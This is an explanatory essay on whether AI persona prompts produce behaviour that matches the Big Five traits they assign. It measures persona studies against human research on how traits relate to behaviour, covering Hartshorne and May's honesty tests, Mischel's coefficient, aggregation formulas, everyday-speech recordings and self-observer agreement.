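# Do AI personas act out their assigned traits? The human link between traits and behaviour as a yardstick

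## What a trait score is, and what a persona prompt changes

Personality traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in a particular way, and psychologists have mostly measured them with questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often after adding a persona prompt, a text that specifies the character the model is to play. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how far people act in line with the traits they report, and the same question now applies to models given a persona.

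Suppose a developer writes a persona prompt to make a chatbot "extremely extraverted". On a questionnaire, the chatbot gives itself the top mark for being talkative. But when a user asks how its weekend was, it answers in two flat sentences that the weekend was fine and that it stayed in. Has the persona failed?

### When a quiet answer is a failure

W. W. Norton's *Traits and Types*, a chapter of a personality textbook, links a trait to a person's average behaviour over time and across situations. An introvert will still sometimes act more extraverted than an extravert. The psychologist Will Fleeson describes this variation as a "density distribution", a curve showing how often a person is at each level of extraversion over, say, a fortnight. A typical person's curve covers nearly all of a seven-point scale. Two people's curves therefore overlap a good deal, and the extravert is the one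 whose curve is centred higher.

*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) turned the idea into a count of acts. On this account, calling Mary arrogant means that she performed many arrogant acts over some period of observation, relative to a norm for such acts. The account allows for lapses. Buss and Craik also had panels of judges rate how good an example of a trait each of 100 acts was. "A monosyllabic response to the conversational overture" was among the clearest cases of aloofness, while visiting a museum alone was a marginal one. The chatbot's two sentences resemble the monosyllabic response, so they count as one aloof act, which is only weak evidence of an aloof trait.

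The comparison with a norm matters as much as the counting. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* points out that almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Yet the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue, because people's ranking stays the same. A fair test of the chatbot would therefore compare it, over many conversations of the same kind, with the same model under an introverted persona or no persona. If the extraverted persona were no more talkative than the others, it would fail by the human standard.

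A persona can also be held to a stricter standard than people are, because its traits were written as a specification and theirs were not. The prompt specified "extremely", so a developer who wanted every reply to be lively could reasonably complain about a single dull one.

### The Big Five, self-reports and observer ratings

Most of this research uses the Big Five, five broad dimensions of personality. Sanjay Srivastava, in a guide on a University of Oregon website, gives typical adjectives for each:

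- Extraversion: talkative, energetic, assertive.
- Agreeableness: sympathetic, kind, affectionate.
- Conscientiousness: organised, thorough, planful.
- Neuroticism: tense, moody, anxious.
- Openness to experience: imaginative, insightful, with wide interests.

Psychologists found these dimensions by factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies which descriptions tend to go together when people rate themselves or one another. Descriptions in the same group don't always fit the same person. Srivastava gives the example of the strong, silent type, who is assertive but not talkative. Similarly, the chatbot's two curt sentences suggest it isn't talkative, but they could still be assertive, and a researcher who counted only words would miss that.

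A self-report is a set of answers about oneself. UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* describes a questionnaire with 44 items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the extraversion items is "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The score for a trait is the average of the answers to its items. People have good access to evidence about themselves, since they are present in every situation of their own lives, but W. W. Norton's *Personality Data* lists some familiar problems with self-reports. Many people flatter themselves, and others overlook whatever is most constant in them.

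The second route is an observer rating, in which acquaintances or strangers score the person on similar scales. David Funder, who wrote the same textbook, asks students to name the two people on campus who know them best, then averages those two people's ratings. A close acquaintance can draw on hundreds of behaviours in dozens of settings, but not on the person's private thoughts. The third route is to record behaviour directly and count something, such as jokes told or minutes spent talking.

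All three routes have counterparts for language models, but none is exactly the same as in humans. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) obtained self-reports by giving a model one item with its answer scale and recording the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. They presented each item separately so that earlier items could not influence later answers. For observer ratings, researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the dialogue and scores the traits in it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the judge has only the conversation that researchers elicited for it. The judge therefore has less information about its subject than a college friend would have about a person.

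### The persona prompt

Persona prompts often string together adjectives for a trait. The prompt that Serapio-García and colleagues used starts with an instruction to match a description, followed by a few lines of neutral biography (such as "I like to remodel homes") and then the trait: "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Qualifiers set the level. Putting "extremely" before every adjective gives the chatbot in the opening example, and "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" gives a mildly quiet one. The assigned trait is the trait and level that the prompt specifies.

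A persona prompt can specify only part of a personality. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) sets one of the five traits high and leaves the other four unspecified, and it includes a further condition that specifies none. A person has some level of all five traits, whether or not anyone measures them.

The word "talkative" appears in both the sample prompt and the questionnaire item, so a model can score 5 on that item by matching the word, even if it has no disposition to talk. High questionnaire scores are therefore weaker evidence of a trait in a persona than in a person, at least where the prompt and the test share vocabulary.

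### Two ways to state the size of a link

Studies of people mostly report the correlation r. Let x be each person's trait score and y a measure of behaviour, such as parties attended in a year, with x̄ and ȳ the averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large when people who score above average on one measure also score above average on the other, and the denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. When y is behaviour, r is the trait-behaviour correlation.

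Experiments more often compare two groups and report the standardised mean difference, d. This is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (the typical distance of a case from its own group's average). A d of 1 means the group averages are one standard deviation apart.

For two groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

The 4 in the formula comes from squaring d/2. If we measure everything in within-group standard deviations, the variance inside each group is 1. The two group averages lie d/2 above and d/2 below the overall average, which adds a variance of d²/4. The share of total variance that lies between the groups is r², so r² = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which simplifies to the formula.

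Suppose personas with "a bit extraverted" in the prompt average 55 words per reply, personas with "a bit introverted" average 45, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 words. Then d = 10/20 = 0.5 and r = 0.5/√4.25, about .24. If a second researcher replaces "a bit" with "extremely" and the averages move to 70 and 30 with the same standard deviation, then d = 2 and r = 2/√8, about .71. Reply length may depend on assigned extraversion in the same way in both experiments, with a higher correlation in the second only because the assigned levels are further apart.

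This is why an r from an experiment and an r from a survey are hard to compare. *Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2013) distinguishes studies that measure two things in a sample of people from studies that assign one and measure the other. Converting an experimental result to a survey r requires an assumption about w, the distance the experimenter put between the groups, measured in standard deviations of the trait among people. If behaviour rises in a straight line with the trait, the conversion is r = d/√(d² + w²). The usual formula is the special case in which w is 2.

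Pustejovsky's own examples show how much the converted correlation depends on w. Chatzisarantis and colleagues found a correlation of r = .58 between how much support for their own choices 165 high-school students perceived and how firmly they intended to exercise. Edmunds gave one exercise class more supportive teaching than another, and the classes' intentions to keep exercising differed by d = 0.70. The equal-groups formula converts that to an r of about .33. But the classes' reported support differed by 2.18 standard deviations after five weeks and 1.22 after ten, and using those figures for w gives .31 and .50. A persona experiment is like Edmunds's, and it is far from obvious what w should be for a prompt with "extremely" in front of every adjective.

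### Two measurements in people, three in a persona

Psychologists never observe extraversion directly. They infer it from questionnaire answers, behaviour, or both, and these two measurements are linked. Even the questionnaire measures the trait only indirectly. Shchebetenko argues in *Personality Reported* that an answer to "I am talkative" most directly expresses how respondents see themselves. That self-image depends on remembered behaviour, comparisons with other people, and the appeal of the word.

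Researchers set a persona's trait level in advance, so they know it exactly. They can compare this assigned level with both the model's self-report and its behaviour, as well as comparing those two with each other. In people, only the link between self-report and behaviour is available. To study the three links separately, researchers keep the persona prompt fixed and collect the self-report and the behaviour separately. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), for instance, put each of 30 persona descriptions, word for word, before the task text and used different prompts for the questionnaires and the behavioural tasks. In the table, "expressed trait" means the trait shown in what the model writes or does, whether the score comes from raters, software or a count of acts.

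| Link | The opening example | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned trait to self-report | "Extremely extraverted" and a top mark: they match | None in an ordinary study |
| Assigned trait to expressed trait | "Extremely extraverted" and two flat sentences: a mismatch, on one occasion | None in an ordinary study; experiments that instruct people to act a trait come nearest |
| Self-report to expressed trait | A top mark and two flat sentences: a mismatch, on one occasion | The trait-behaviour correlation, and the agreement between self-reports and observer ratings |

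Almost all of the human literature is about the last row. A paper that shows a model's writing following its prompt measures the second link, which is different from what a human trait-behaviour correlation measures.

Trait words and persona prompts also differ in their causal relation to behaviour. For Buss and Craik, a trait word summarises past acts without explaining them, so calling someone dominant does not explain why she took charge after the accident. Other psychologists treat traits as inner causes, but they have to infer those causes from their supposed effects. A persona prompt comes before the acts and is part of the input from which the model produces each reply. A researcher can therefore test its influence by changing one adjective and running the conversation again.

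The same fact complicates the third link. Suppose that across many personas the assigned level correlates .95 with self-report and .24 with talkativeness, and that nothing except the prompt connects the two. Self-report and talkativeness will then correlate at .95 × .24, or about .23. That falls within the .20 to .30 range that Walter Mischel named the "personality coefficient", the usual correlation in people between a questionnaire trait and a single behaviour. But here the questionnaire answers follow the prompt almost perfectly, and the correlation is low almost entirely because behaviour follows the prompt only weakly. Among personas with identical prompts, the correlation would vanish, because self-report predicts behaviour only through the prompt.

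Some researchers object to describing models by human personality traits. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, list six criteria for a human trait. It must be internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, an influence on behaviour, and an apt description of the person. They conclude that models' answers to Big Five tests meet none of these criteria in full, though they allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own, different from human personality, that would meet them. The objection applies most strongly to treating a model's self-report as evidence of an inner disposition. It applies less to an assigned trait, which is only a specification, because one can check whether output meets it without settling what, if anything, lies behind that output.

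## How weakly traits predict a single act

Mischel's personality coefficient summed up some forty years of disappointing results, the best known of which came from American schools in the 1920s. Many educators then thought of honesty as a trait that a teacher could build into a child and that would govern the child's conduct everywhere else. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, set out to measure whether children behave as if they had such a trait.

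### The honesty tests of 1928

Hartshorne and May's main sample was 10,865 pupils, who each spent about four hours on the tests. The pupils came from private schools, village schools, an orphanage and crowded city districts (Fairchild, 2006). The researchers wanted situations where a child could deceive with no apparent risk, but where they could later find out exactly what the child had done.

In one test, pupils answered 120 vocabulary questions. The researchers collected and copied the papers, then at a later lesson handed back the originals with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work. Any answer that was better than in the copy counted as cheating. Another test asked children to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. In one version, three successes in a row would happen by luck once in 4,096 tries, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeped. To test stealing, the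 researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles with a dime in it. They had numbered the boxes by seating plan, and they checked which ones came back without the coin. Other tests gave children chances to cheat at athletics, party games and homework. To test lying, the researchers asked the children whether they had cheated.

Hartshorne and May then correlated the tests with one another. The correlations ranged from −.003 to .312, according to Krahe in *Personality and Social Psychology*. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, puts the average at about .20 for any two tests of the same quality, whether honesty, self-control or altruism. If half the children cheated on the vocabulary test and half kept the dime, a correlation of .20 would mean that 60 per cent of those who cheated also kept the dime, against 40 per cent of those who didn't cheat. Hartshorne and May concluded that there is no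 unified trait of honesty, and that a child's conduct depends mostly on the situation and on what the child has learned in similar ones.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that the researchers, not the children, had decided which acts belonged together. In Krahe's illustration, a child lies to escape punishment but has no reason to steal, because she gets plenty of pocket money. Her behaviour makes sense and may be quite stable, but it lowers the correlation between lying and stealing. The objection seems right for lying and stealing, but it is less persuasive for two tests that both tempt a child to inflate a score.

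Croom adds that children are a poor sample to generalise from, since later studies found behaviour more closely interrelated in adolescents and adults. Hartshorne and May looked for such a change among the children they studied and found that consistency barely increased between the fifth and eighth grades, though that is only a few years.

### Mischel's ceiling

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel reviewed this and much other research and found little support for consistency in personality outside certain areas of intellectual functioning. He put the ceiling at about .30 for correlations between a personality measure and an act, and between acts in two different situations. Richard Nisbett raised it to .40 in 1980. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is 9 per cent at .30 and 16 per cent at .40.

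The critics who became known as situationists argued that if traits account for so little, situations must account for most of the rest. Some also concluded that people are mistaken when they see stable characters in one another. The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote, in a line Croom quotes, that "there is no empirical basis for the existence of character traits".

The fact that traits predict an act weakly doesn't show that situations affect it strongly. The 84 to 91 per cent of variation in behaviour that a trait questionnaire doesn't explain includes the effects of the situation, but also those of the person's other traits, passing moods, errors in the questionnaire and chance. Researchers have to measure the effect of situations directly to learn how much they matter.

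Mischel's own later summary was milder than Harman's. Mischel wrote that researchers "had been looking in the wrong places" for the coherence of personality. They had assumed it would appear as a stable ranking of people on each trait, whatever the situation.

W. W. Norton's textbook converts the correlation between a trait and an act into a rate of correct predictions. If half of all people score high on the trait and half perform the act, the rate is 50 per cent plus half the correlation. A correlation of .40 therefore gives 70 per cent, and .25 gives about 62 per cent. An employer choosing whom to send on an expensive training course would find 70 per cent accuracy useful.

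However, this conversion treats both trait and behaviour as yes-or-no, so it overstates how well traits that come in degrees predict behaviour. If both measures follow bell curves and we predict above-average behaviour from everyone with an above-average trait score, we will be right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 63 per cent for r = .40 and 58 per cent for r = .25, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

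### Famous situations on the same scale

Social psychologists usually reported the effect of a situation as a difference between groups, which was hard to compare with a trait correlation. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the results of some of the field's best-known experiments to correlations (r).

One of these was John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 study of students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They sent each student to another building to give a talk, and on the way the student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Some students had been told that they had a few minutes to spare and others that they were already late. Among the 40 students in the final analysis, 63 per cent of those in the least hurry offered some help, compared with 10 per cent of those in the greatest hurry. Writers on ethics have cited the result ever since as proof that circumstances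 overwhelm character. The correlation between hurry and helping was −.39.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments gave similar figures. Milgram told volunteers to give another man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact simulated. In the version Croom describes, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram also varied the isolation of the victim, which correlated .42 with obedience, and the closeness of the authority figure, which correlated .36. Funder and Ozer found correlations of −.38 between the number of bystanders and helping, and −.36 between the size of an incentive and attitude change.

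Anyone who dismisses .40 as trivial therefore has to dismiss Milgram's results too. Funder and Ozer had also picked classic studies, whose effects are presumably larger than most. W. W. Norton's textbook cites a wide review of social psychology (Richard and colleagues, 2003) that found a typical situational effect of .21, with about two-thirds of effects between .06 and .36.

This doesn't show that persons and situations are equally powerful, because the distance between an experimenter's conditions affects the converted correlation here too.

 

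Darley and Batson compared students who were late with students who were a few minutes early. The measured effect of hurry might well have been larger if they had compared students with an hour to spare and students about to miss an exam. Hurry also leaves much of the students' behaviour unexplained. In the middle condition, every student heard the same instruction to go straight over, yet 45 per cent helped and the rest did not.

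In *The Power of Personality*, Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues compared traits with two predictors that few people doubt, socioeconomic status and cognitive ability. They looked at how well each predicts death, divorce and occupational attainment, three outcomes that matter to almost everyone. They used only studies that followed people over time after measuring them, and favoured those that controlled for background factors such as earlier illness.

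The benchmark correlations with mortality were tiny, at .02 for low socioeconomic status and .06 for low IQ. Across the three outcomes, the effects of traits were indistinguishable in size from those of status and ability. Small correlations can still matter a lot when the outcome is serious. Roberts and colleagues mention an aspirin study in which a correlation of about .03 corresponded to 85 fewer heart attacks.

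This is good evidence that traits are worth measuring, but weaker evidence that they predict single acts. A divorce or a career usually reflects years of behaviour, along with a spouse's behaviour, an employer's decisions and luck.

### The arithmetic of averages

A more direct way to reply to Mischel is to accept that a trait predicts a single act badly and work out how well it predicts many acts together. This depends on r, the correlation between the trait score and a single act, and on ρ (rho), the correlation between one act and another. Hartshorne and May measured ρ.

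Put every measure on a scale with a variance of 1, and suppose that r and ρ are the same for all the acts. Add up k acts. The covariance of the total with the trait is kr, since each act contributes r. The variance of the total is k, from the acts themselves, plus k(k − 1)ρ, from all the pairings between them. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the trait and the total, which is the same as its correlation with the average:

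r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

With r = .25 and ρ = .20, the trait's correlation with ten acts combined is .25 × √(10/2.8), or about .47. The correlation rises because chance influences on individual acts partly cancel out, so the total better reflects what the acts have in common. The trait itself is no stronger. The table keeps r at .25 and varies ρ.

| Acts averaged | ρ = .10 | ρ = .20 | ρ = .40 |
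|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| 5 | .47 | .42 | .35 |
| 10 | .57 | .47 | .37 |
| 50 | .73 | .54 | .39 |
| No limit | .79 | .56 | .40 |

Averaging helps most when a person's acts are least consistent, because there is more chance variation to remove. According to W. W. Norton's textbook, how loudly people talk and how much they gesture are likely to be consistent across situations, while goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the occasion.

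The right-hand column matters for personas because a model may behave in nearly the same way every time it is given the same persona prompt. If it does, ρ is high and averaging more replies will hardly raise the correlation, so a researcher could not attribute a low correlation to chance variation in a single reply.

The bottom row is r/√ρ. No correlation can exceed 1, so r cannot exceed √ρ, at least for a large set of acts that all have the same correlation with the trait and the same correlation with one another. When ρ is .20, √ρ is about .45, so even a perfect measure of honesty could correlate no more than about .45 with one of Hartshorne and May's tests. Mischel's .30 and Nisbett's .40 are just below that. Situationists cited low correlations between traits and acts alongside low correlations between acts, but the second finding largely accounts for the first.

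Hartshorne and May's data show the effect of adding tests together. Their measures of altruism, which they called service, correlated only .23 with each other on average. But Croom points out that the total score on the five tests correlated .61 with the child's reputation for service. Applied in reverse, the formula gives a correlation of about .38 between a single test and reputation. Reputation is also a kind of average, since the teachers and classmates who rated each child had watched the child on many occasions.

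Seymour Epstein (1979) found that people's average behaviour over many days is far more predictable than their behaviour on a single day. If single days correlate with each other at ρ, the average of k days correlates with the average of k other days at kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For example, if ρ is .20, the averages of two separate fortnights correlate at .78.

Averaging cannot improve the forecast for one particular occasion. A teacher who wants to predict whether this child will take this dime still has to rely on a correlation of r = .25. Funder replies that people rarely want such forecasts, because someone choosing a roommate or an employee wants to know how that person will generally act.

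An average can also hide a regular pattern. Krahe describes a person who becomes dominant whenever someone challenges his or her authority. That person may look only moderately dominant when averaged over a month, but anyone who knew the pattern could predict the outbursts quite well. A person's role can have a similar effect.

### Traits as distributions of states

Fleeson defines a trait as a density distribution of states, where a state is the person's level of the trait at a given moment. The centre of the distribution is an average over many moments, so averaging is part of how the trait is defined. The same person can be very extraverted at lunch and very introverted by three o'clock.

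Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) pooled fifteen studies that sampled people's states in daily life. According to *How Stable, Really?*, participants filled in an ordinary trait questionnaire and repeatedly used trait adjectives to rate how they had behaved during the previous half hour. Trait scores correlated with people's average states at between .42 and .56, well above Mischel's ceiling.

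One person's states varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other, so ρ, the share of all variation in states that lies between people, must have been below .50. Multiplying Fleeson and Gallagher's figures for averages, .42 and .56, by √.50 gives about .30 and .40, the most they imply for a single half hour. Mischel and Nisbett gave roughly the same figures as ceilings for one act.

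An important weakness of this evidence is that participants rated their own states, so the same person supplied both sides of the correlation. A woman who thinks of herself as lively may tick "talkative" for a half hour in which she said little, and her state ratings will then match her questionnaire whatever she did. Epstein had already warned, in a remark that Krahe quotes, that consistent self-descriptions are "a far cry from demonstrating that the behaviour itself is consistent". Asking about the last half hour probably reduces this bias compared with asking what someone is like in general, but doesn't remove it. Recordings of what people say are a better check.

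In a 1977 review, Jack Block found the evidence for consistency "extremely erratic" when it came from laboratory tests, whereas ratings by people who knew the subject supported it well. Aggregation may again explain part of the difference, since an acquaintance's rating draws on many occasions and a laboratory test often records only one. Raters may also see more consistency than there is. Hartshorne and May avoided that bias by directly recording what the children did, and their tests gave some of the lowest correlations.

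### What the debate settled

Most personality psychologists now accept that a trait score predicts a single act weakly and a person's average behaviour moderately to strongly. The correlations are perhaps .20 to .40 for a single act and about .40 to .60 for the average. The upper end of the range for averages is less secure than the single-act range because it rests largely on self-rated states and on reputations.

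The human figure to compare personas with therefore depends on how much behaviour is averaged. A correlation of .25 between personas' extraversion scores and the talkativeness of one reply each would be about the same as in people. The same correlation after averaging fifty varied conversations per persona would be well below the human figure.

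## Traits in recorded human conversation, and what strangers notice

Fleeson and Gallagher's correlations of .42 to .56 all came from people rating their own behaviour. If researchers record the behaviour instead, someone else can count what a person said and did, so the count doesn't depend on that person's flattering or faulty memory. Recordings are also the human evidence most like a persona experiment, in which the researcher usually has little more than a conversation to analyse.

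### A recorder worn for days

The Electronically Activated Recorder is a small audio recorder that people carry through an ordinary day. It switches on for perhaps 30 seconds every 12 minutes, without the wearer knowing when. Research assistants later listen to each snippet, note details such as whether the wearer was alone, laughing, arguing or on the phone, and transcribe what the wearer said. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) then sorts the words into categories, such as swear words, pronouns and words for negative emotions. This gives each wearer a set of percentages, such as laughter in 8 per cent of snippets.

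Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker (2006), in *Personality in its natural habitat*, followed 96 college students for two days and correlated measures like these with the students' Big Five scores. Extraverted students spent less time alone, agreeable students swore less, and emotionally stable students argued less. For every trait except openness, the links often differed between men and women. With only 96 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about .20 in either direction, so chance could easily create or hide a link of the size psychologists expect here.

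Tackman, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *‘Personality in Its Natural Habitat’ Revisited*, repeated the analysis on 462 people from four other projects. They were 183 adults from a meditation trial in Atlanta, 52 partners of breast cancer patients, 120 adults who had recently separated from a spouse, and 107 older adults with an average age of 76. The maximum time people wore the recorder ranged from two to six days across the projects, and the average number of usable snippets per person ranged from about 180 to 390.

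The team compared each trait with 44 coded behaviours and 74 measures of language. If traits and behaviour were unrelated, about six correlations per trait would have reached statistical significance by chance. All five traits had far more.

| Trait | Significant links | Examples, with r |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 51 | Blaming others .31; negative-emotion words .23; complaining .17 |
| Extraversion | 36 | Total words spoken .28; time spent talking .20; laughing .14 |
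| Conscientiousness | 28 | Blaming others −.19; swearing −.17; substantive conversation .13 |
| Openness | 26 | Common verbs −.22; words about the present −.19; analytic language .12 |
| Agreeableness | 22 | Expressing gratitude .13; saying "we" .12; swearing −.11 |

The traits show in talk, mostly in the ways their definitions would suggest, but the links are weak. The average significant correlation was between .11 and .16, depending on the trait, and even that overstates the typical link because it leaves out correlations too small to reach significance. The differences between men and women largely disappeared. Only 31 of 620 comparisons (5 per cent) showed one, about as many as chance would produce.

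Some results are odd. Agreeable people spent less time outdoors (−.17), and conscientious people spent more time eating and drinking (.22). This may be partly because Tackman and colleagues pooled raw scores from four very different groups, so differences between the groups also affect the correlations. If the older adults were calmer than the recently separated adults and also swore less, neuroticism would correlate with swearing in the pooled data even if the two were unrelated within each group. The team kept such differences on purpose because it wanted results that hold across a broad population, but the differences make it harder to tell how much of a link comes from the trait itself.

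Time spent talking correlated almost as strongly with neuroticism (.19) as with extraversion (.20), so scoring extraversion by counting words can mislead. A listener who took every talkative person for an extravert would misjudge many anxious people. Different aspects of extraversion can also correlate with language in opposite directions. Assertive people used more words about the present, while energetic people used fewer, and an overall extraversion score hides both patterns.

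### Why the recordings give lower figures

The correlation between extraversion and talk is .20 to .28, about half as strong as the correlations Fleeson and Gallagher found, although both are based on averages over days. Some of the gap is probably because the same person no longer supplies both the trait score and the measure of behaviour.

The recorder studies also count one narrow behaviour at a time. Averaging over days removes the effects of chance events on a particular day, but not the effects of lasting influences other than the trait. For example, an introvert who works in a call centre will talk a lot every week. A broader measure that combined talking with laughing, phoning and going out would be less sensitive to any one such influence.

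The human standard for averaged behaviour therefore needs to be lower when the behaviour is a single count. Correlations of about .40 to .60 apply to broad measures, such as self-rated states and reputations. For one recorded behaviour averaged over days, the human correlation is about .20 to .30 when the behaviour is central to the trait, and often nearer .10 when it isn't. If personas' extraversion scores correlated .25 with their average reply length over fifty conversations, the link would be about as strong as it is in people on this measure.

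### Predicting one's own recordings

Trait questions may predict recorded behaviour so poorly because they are vague. Someone can be "outgoing" without making many phone calls. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) asked about the behaviours themselves. In the study, 79 students rated how much they talked on the phone, laughed, argued, watched television and so on, compared with the average person. Each student also named three people who knew them well, such as a close friend, a parent and a romantic partner, and those people rated the student on the same list. The students then wore the recorder from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night.

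Across 20 behaviours, the students' own ratings correlated .26 on average with the recordings. The pooled ratings of friends and relatives also averaged .26, and those of a single friend .23. But when Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, who would be more accurate, the residents expected people to judge themselves better than close acquaintances would for 24 of 25 behaviours. The exception was laughing, where they saw almost no difference.

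The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Students rated their television watching most accurately, with a correlation of .55 between their ratings and the recordings. Their ratings of how much they talked one-on-one were essentially unrelated to the recordings (−.06), while those of friends and relatives correlated at .25. For arguing, students were more accurate (.28) than friends and relatives (−.05), but this comparison is shaky. The average student argued in 0.2 per cent of about 300 snippets, or less than one snippet, so a single recorded quarrel could change a student's rank.

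The recorder gave an incomplete picture of common behaviours too. Three hundred 30-second snippets add up to only two and a half hours over four days, so even a student who knew exactly how much she usually laughed would not have predicted perfectly how much she laughed in the recordings. Raters may also have had different ideas of the "average person" they were comparing the student with. Both problems lower the correlations, so the students probably knew themselves better than the correlation of .26 implies.

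Self-reports seem to match behaviour better when the questions are specific. The average correlation across all 20 behaviours was .26, and few of the trait correlations in the pooled study were that high. But even people's answers to precise questions about their own phone calls or laughter leave most of the variation in those behaviours unexplained, so the vagueness of trait words can't be the main reason that self-reports and behaviour differ.

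When Vazire and Mehl used self-ratings and other people's ratings together, the average correlation rose to .33, higher than with either kind alone. The students and their acquaintances evidently knew partly different things.

### Why many words do better than one

Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, pooled studies that relate Big Five scores to the share of words in each of 52 LIWC categories. They distinguished cue validity, the correlation between a word category and people's self-reported traits, from cue utilisation, the correlation between the same category and the traits observers see in those people. For example, swearing is a valid cue if people who call themselves disagreeable swear more, but observers may judge people who swear to be disagreeable whether or not the cue is valid.

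A high score from an LLM judge shows that a persona's writing contains the signs the judge associates with a trait, not that people with the trait write that way. A persona could get the top score for disagreeableness by swearing in every sentence, although the recorder study found a correlation of only −.11 between agreeableness and swearing.

Individual word categories are weak cues to self-reported traits. In the recorder study, most of the notable correlations between a word category and a trait were between .10 and .23. Software that combines many cues does considerably better. Park and colleagues (2015) trained software on social media text from people who had also completed a Big Five questionnaire, and its estimates correlated about .38 with the self-reports. Researchers have since used that figure as a baseline for text written by models.

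Most of the improvement comes from adding up small pieces of evidence. The formula for averaging acts in the previous section works equally well for cues, once each cue is scored so that more of it means more of the trait. Suppose that each of 52 categories correlates .10 with extraversion, and that any two categories correlate .05 with each other. Their sum then correlates with extraversion at

.10 × √[52 / (1 + 51 × .05)] = .38

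These inputs are invented and chosen to match Park's figure, but they show that software can reach a correlation of .38 without any strong cue. The result depends heavily on how much the cues overlap. If every pair of cues correlated .20 instead of .05, their sum would correlate only .22 with extraversion, because the cues would carry more of the same information.

Training also gives the cues different weights, and a cue that is useless alone can earn a weight by correcting another. Take the anxious talkers again. Suppose the amount of talk correlates .20 with extraversion, complaining doesn't correlate with extraversion at all, and talk and complaining correlate .50 with each other. Some of the variation in talk then comes from complaining and has nothing to do with extraversion. If the software subtracts the right amount for complaints, what remains is a cleaner sign of extraversion, and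 the correlation rises to

.20 / √(1 − .50²) = .23

The gain is small for one pair of cues, but software can make thousands of such corrections. It can also learn from individual words that a category would group together.

With so many weights, software can easily fit chance patterns. If three extraverts in a small sample happen to own boats, the software treats "sail" as a sign of extraversion. Researchers therefore have to test it on people whose text it did not train on. It may also fail in a new setting, since what marks an extravert in a status update may not do so in speech. For this reason, Mairesse and Walker (2006), in *Automatic Recognition of Personality in Conversation*, trained models of the five traits on conversation.

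### What people remember of a meeting

The students who wore the recorder described their habits in general. People might be much more accurate if they had to describe only the past hour. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998), in *Do People Know How They Behave?*, tested this with business students in a mock committee meeting. Groups of six had 40 minutes to divide a sum of money among six employees, and each student argued for one employee. Immediately afterwards, the students reported how often they had performed certain acts, such as interrupting someone or reminding the group of the time. The choices were never, once, two or three times, and more than three times.

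Observers watched video recordings of 88 students in the meetings minute by minute, rewinding where necessary, and counted the same 34 acts. Four observers counted each act. On average, a student's report correlated .24 with the observers' pooled count.

Part of the problem was that any two observers' codings of the same film correlated only .40 on average, because acts such as "took the opposite point of view just to be contrary" require a guess about motives. When Gosling and colleagues looked separately at the 12 acts that observers had coded most reliably, the average correlation between the observers' codings and the students' reports rose to .40.

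Even among these 12 acts, students remembered some much better than others. They remembered well whether they had told a joke to lighten a tense moment (.72) or taken charge (.57), and moderately well whether they had reminded the group of the time limit (.41). Their reports of interrupting someone had almost no relation to what was on film (.07). The four acts typical of extraversion averaged .61, the three typical of conscientiousness .44, and the five typical of agreeableness .16.

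Students also tended to overstate how often they did desirable things. For a typical desirable act, 57 per cent reported a higher count than the observers did, 24 per cent reported a lower one, and 19 per cent matched it. People who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire tended to exaggerate more, though the correlation was modest, at .27.

These correlations measure memory for acts, not the link between traits and behaviour, but they suggest one reason trait questionnaires go wrong. Someone who answers a question about being considerate relies on memories of many meetings like this one. Random lapses in those memories will partly cancel out, but consistently overlooking one's own interruptions will bias the answer.

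### Strangers, friends and visible traits

Observers rate a person from an overall impression instead of counting acts. Self-observer agreement is the correlation between their ratings and the person's self-report. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies of more than 44,000 people whom others had rated. The figures below are plain correlations between a self-report and one observer's rating. Connelly and Ones measured emotional stability, which is neuroticism reversed, so the size of the correlation is the same for both.

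| Trait | Stranger | Work colleague | Friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .24 | .40 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .13 | .18 | .38 | .42 |
| Openness | .12 | .20 | .37 | .43 |
| Agreeableness | .09 | .23 | .29 | .37 |
| Neuroticism | .08 | .14 | .33 | .43 |

Strangers' ratings agree somewhat with how people rate themselves on extraversion, but very little on the other four traits. Friends' ratings agree more closely on all five. The improvement is greatest for neuroticism, where friends' agreement is about four times that of strangers. For extraversion, friends' agreement is less than double that of strangers, because strangers already judge that trait better than the others.

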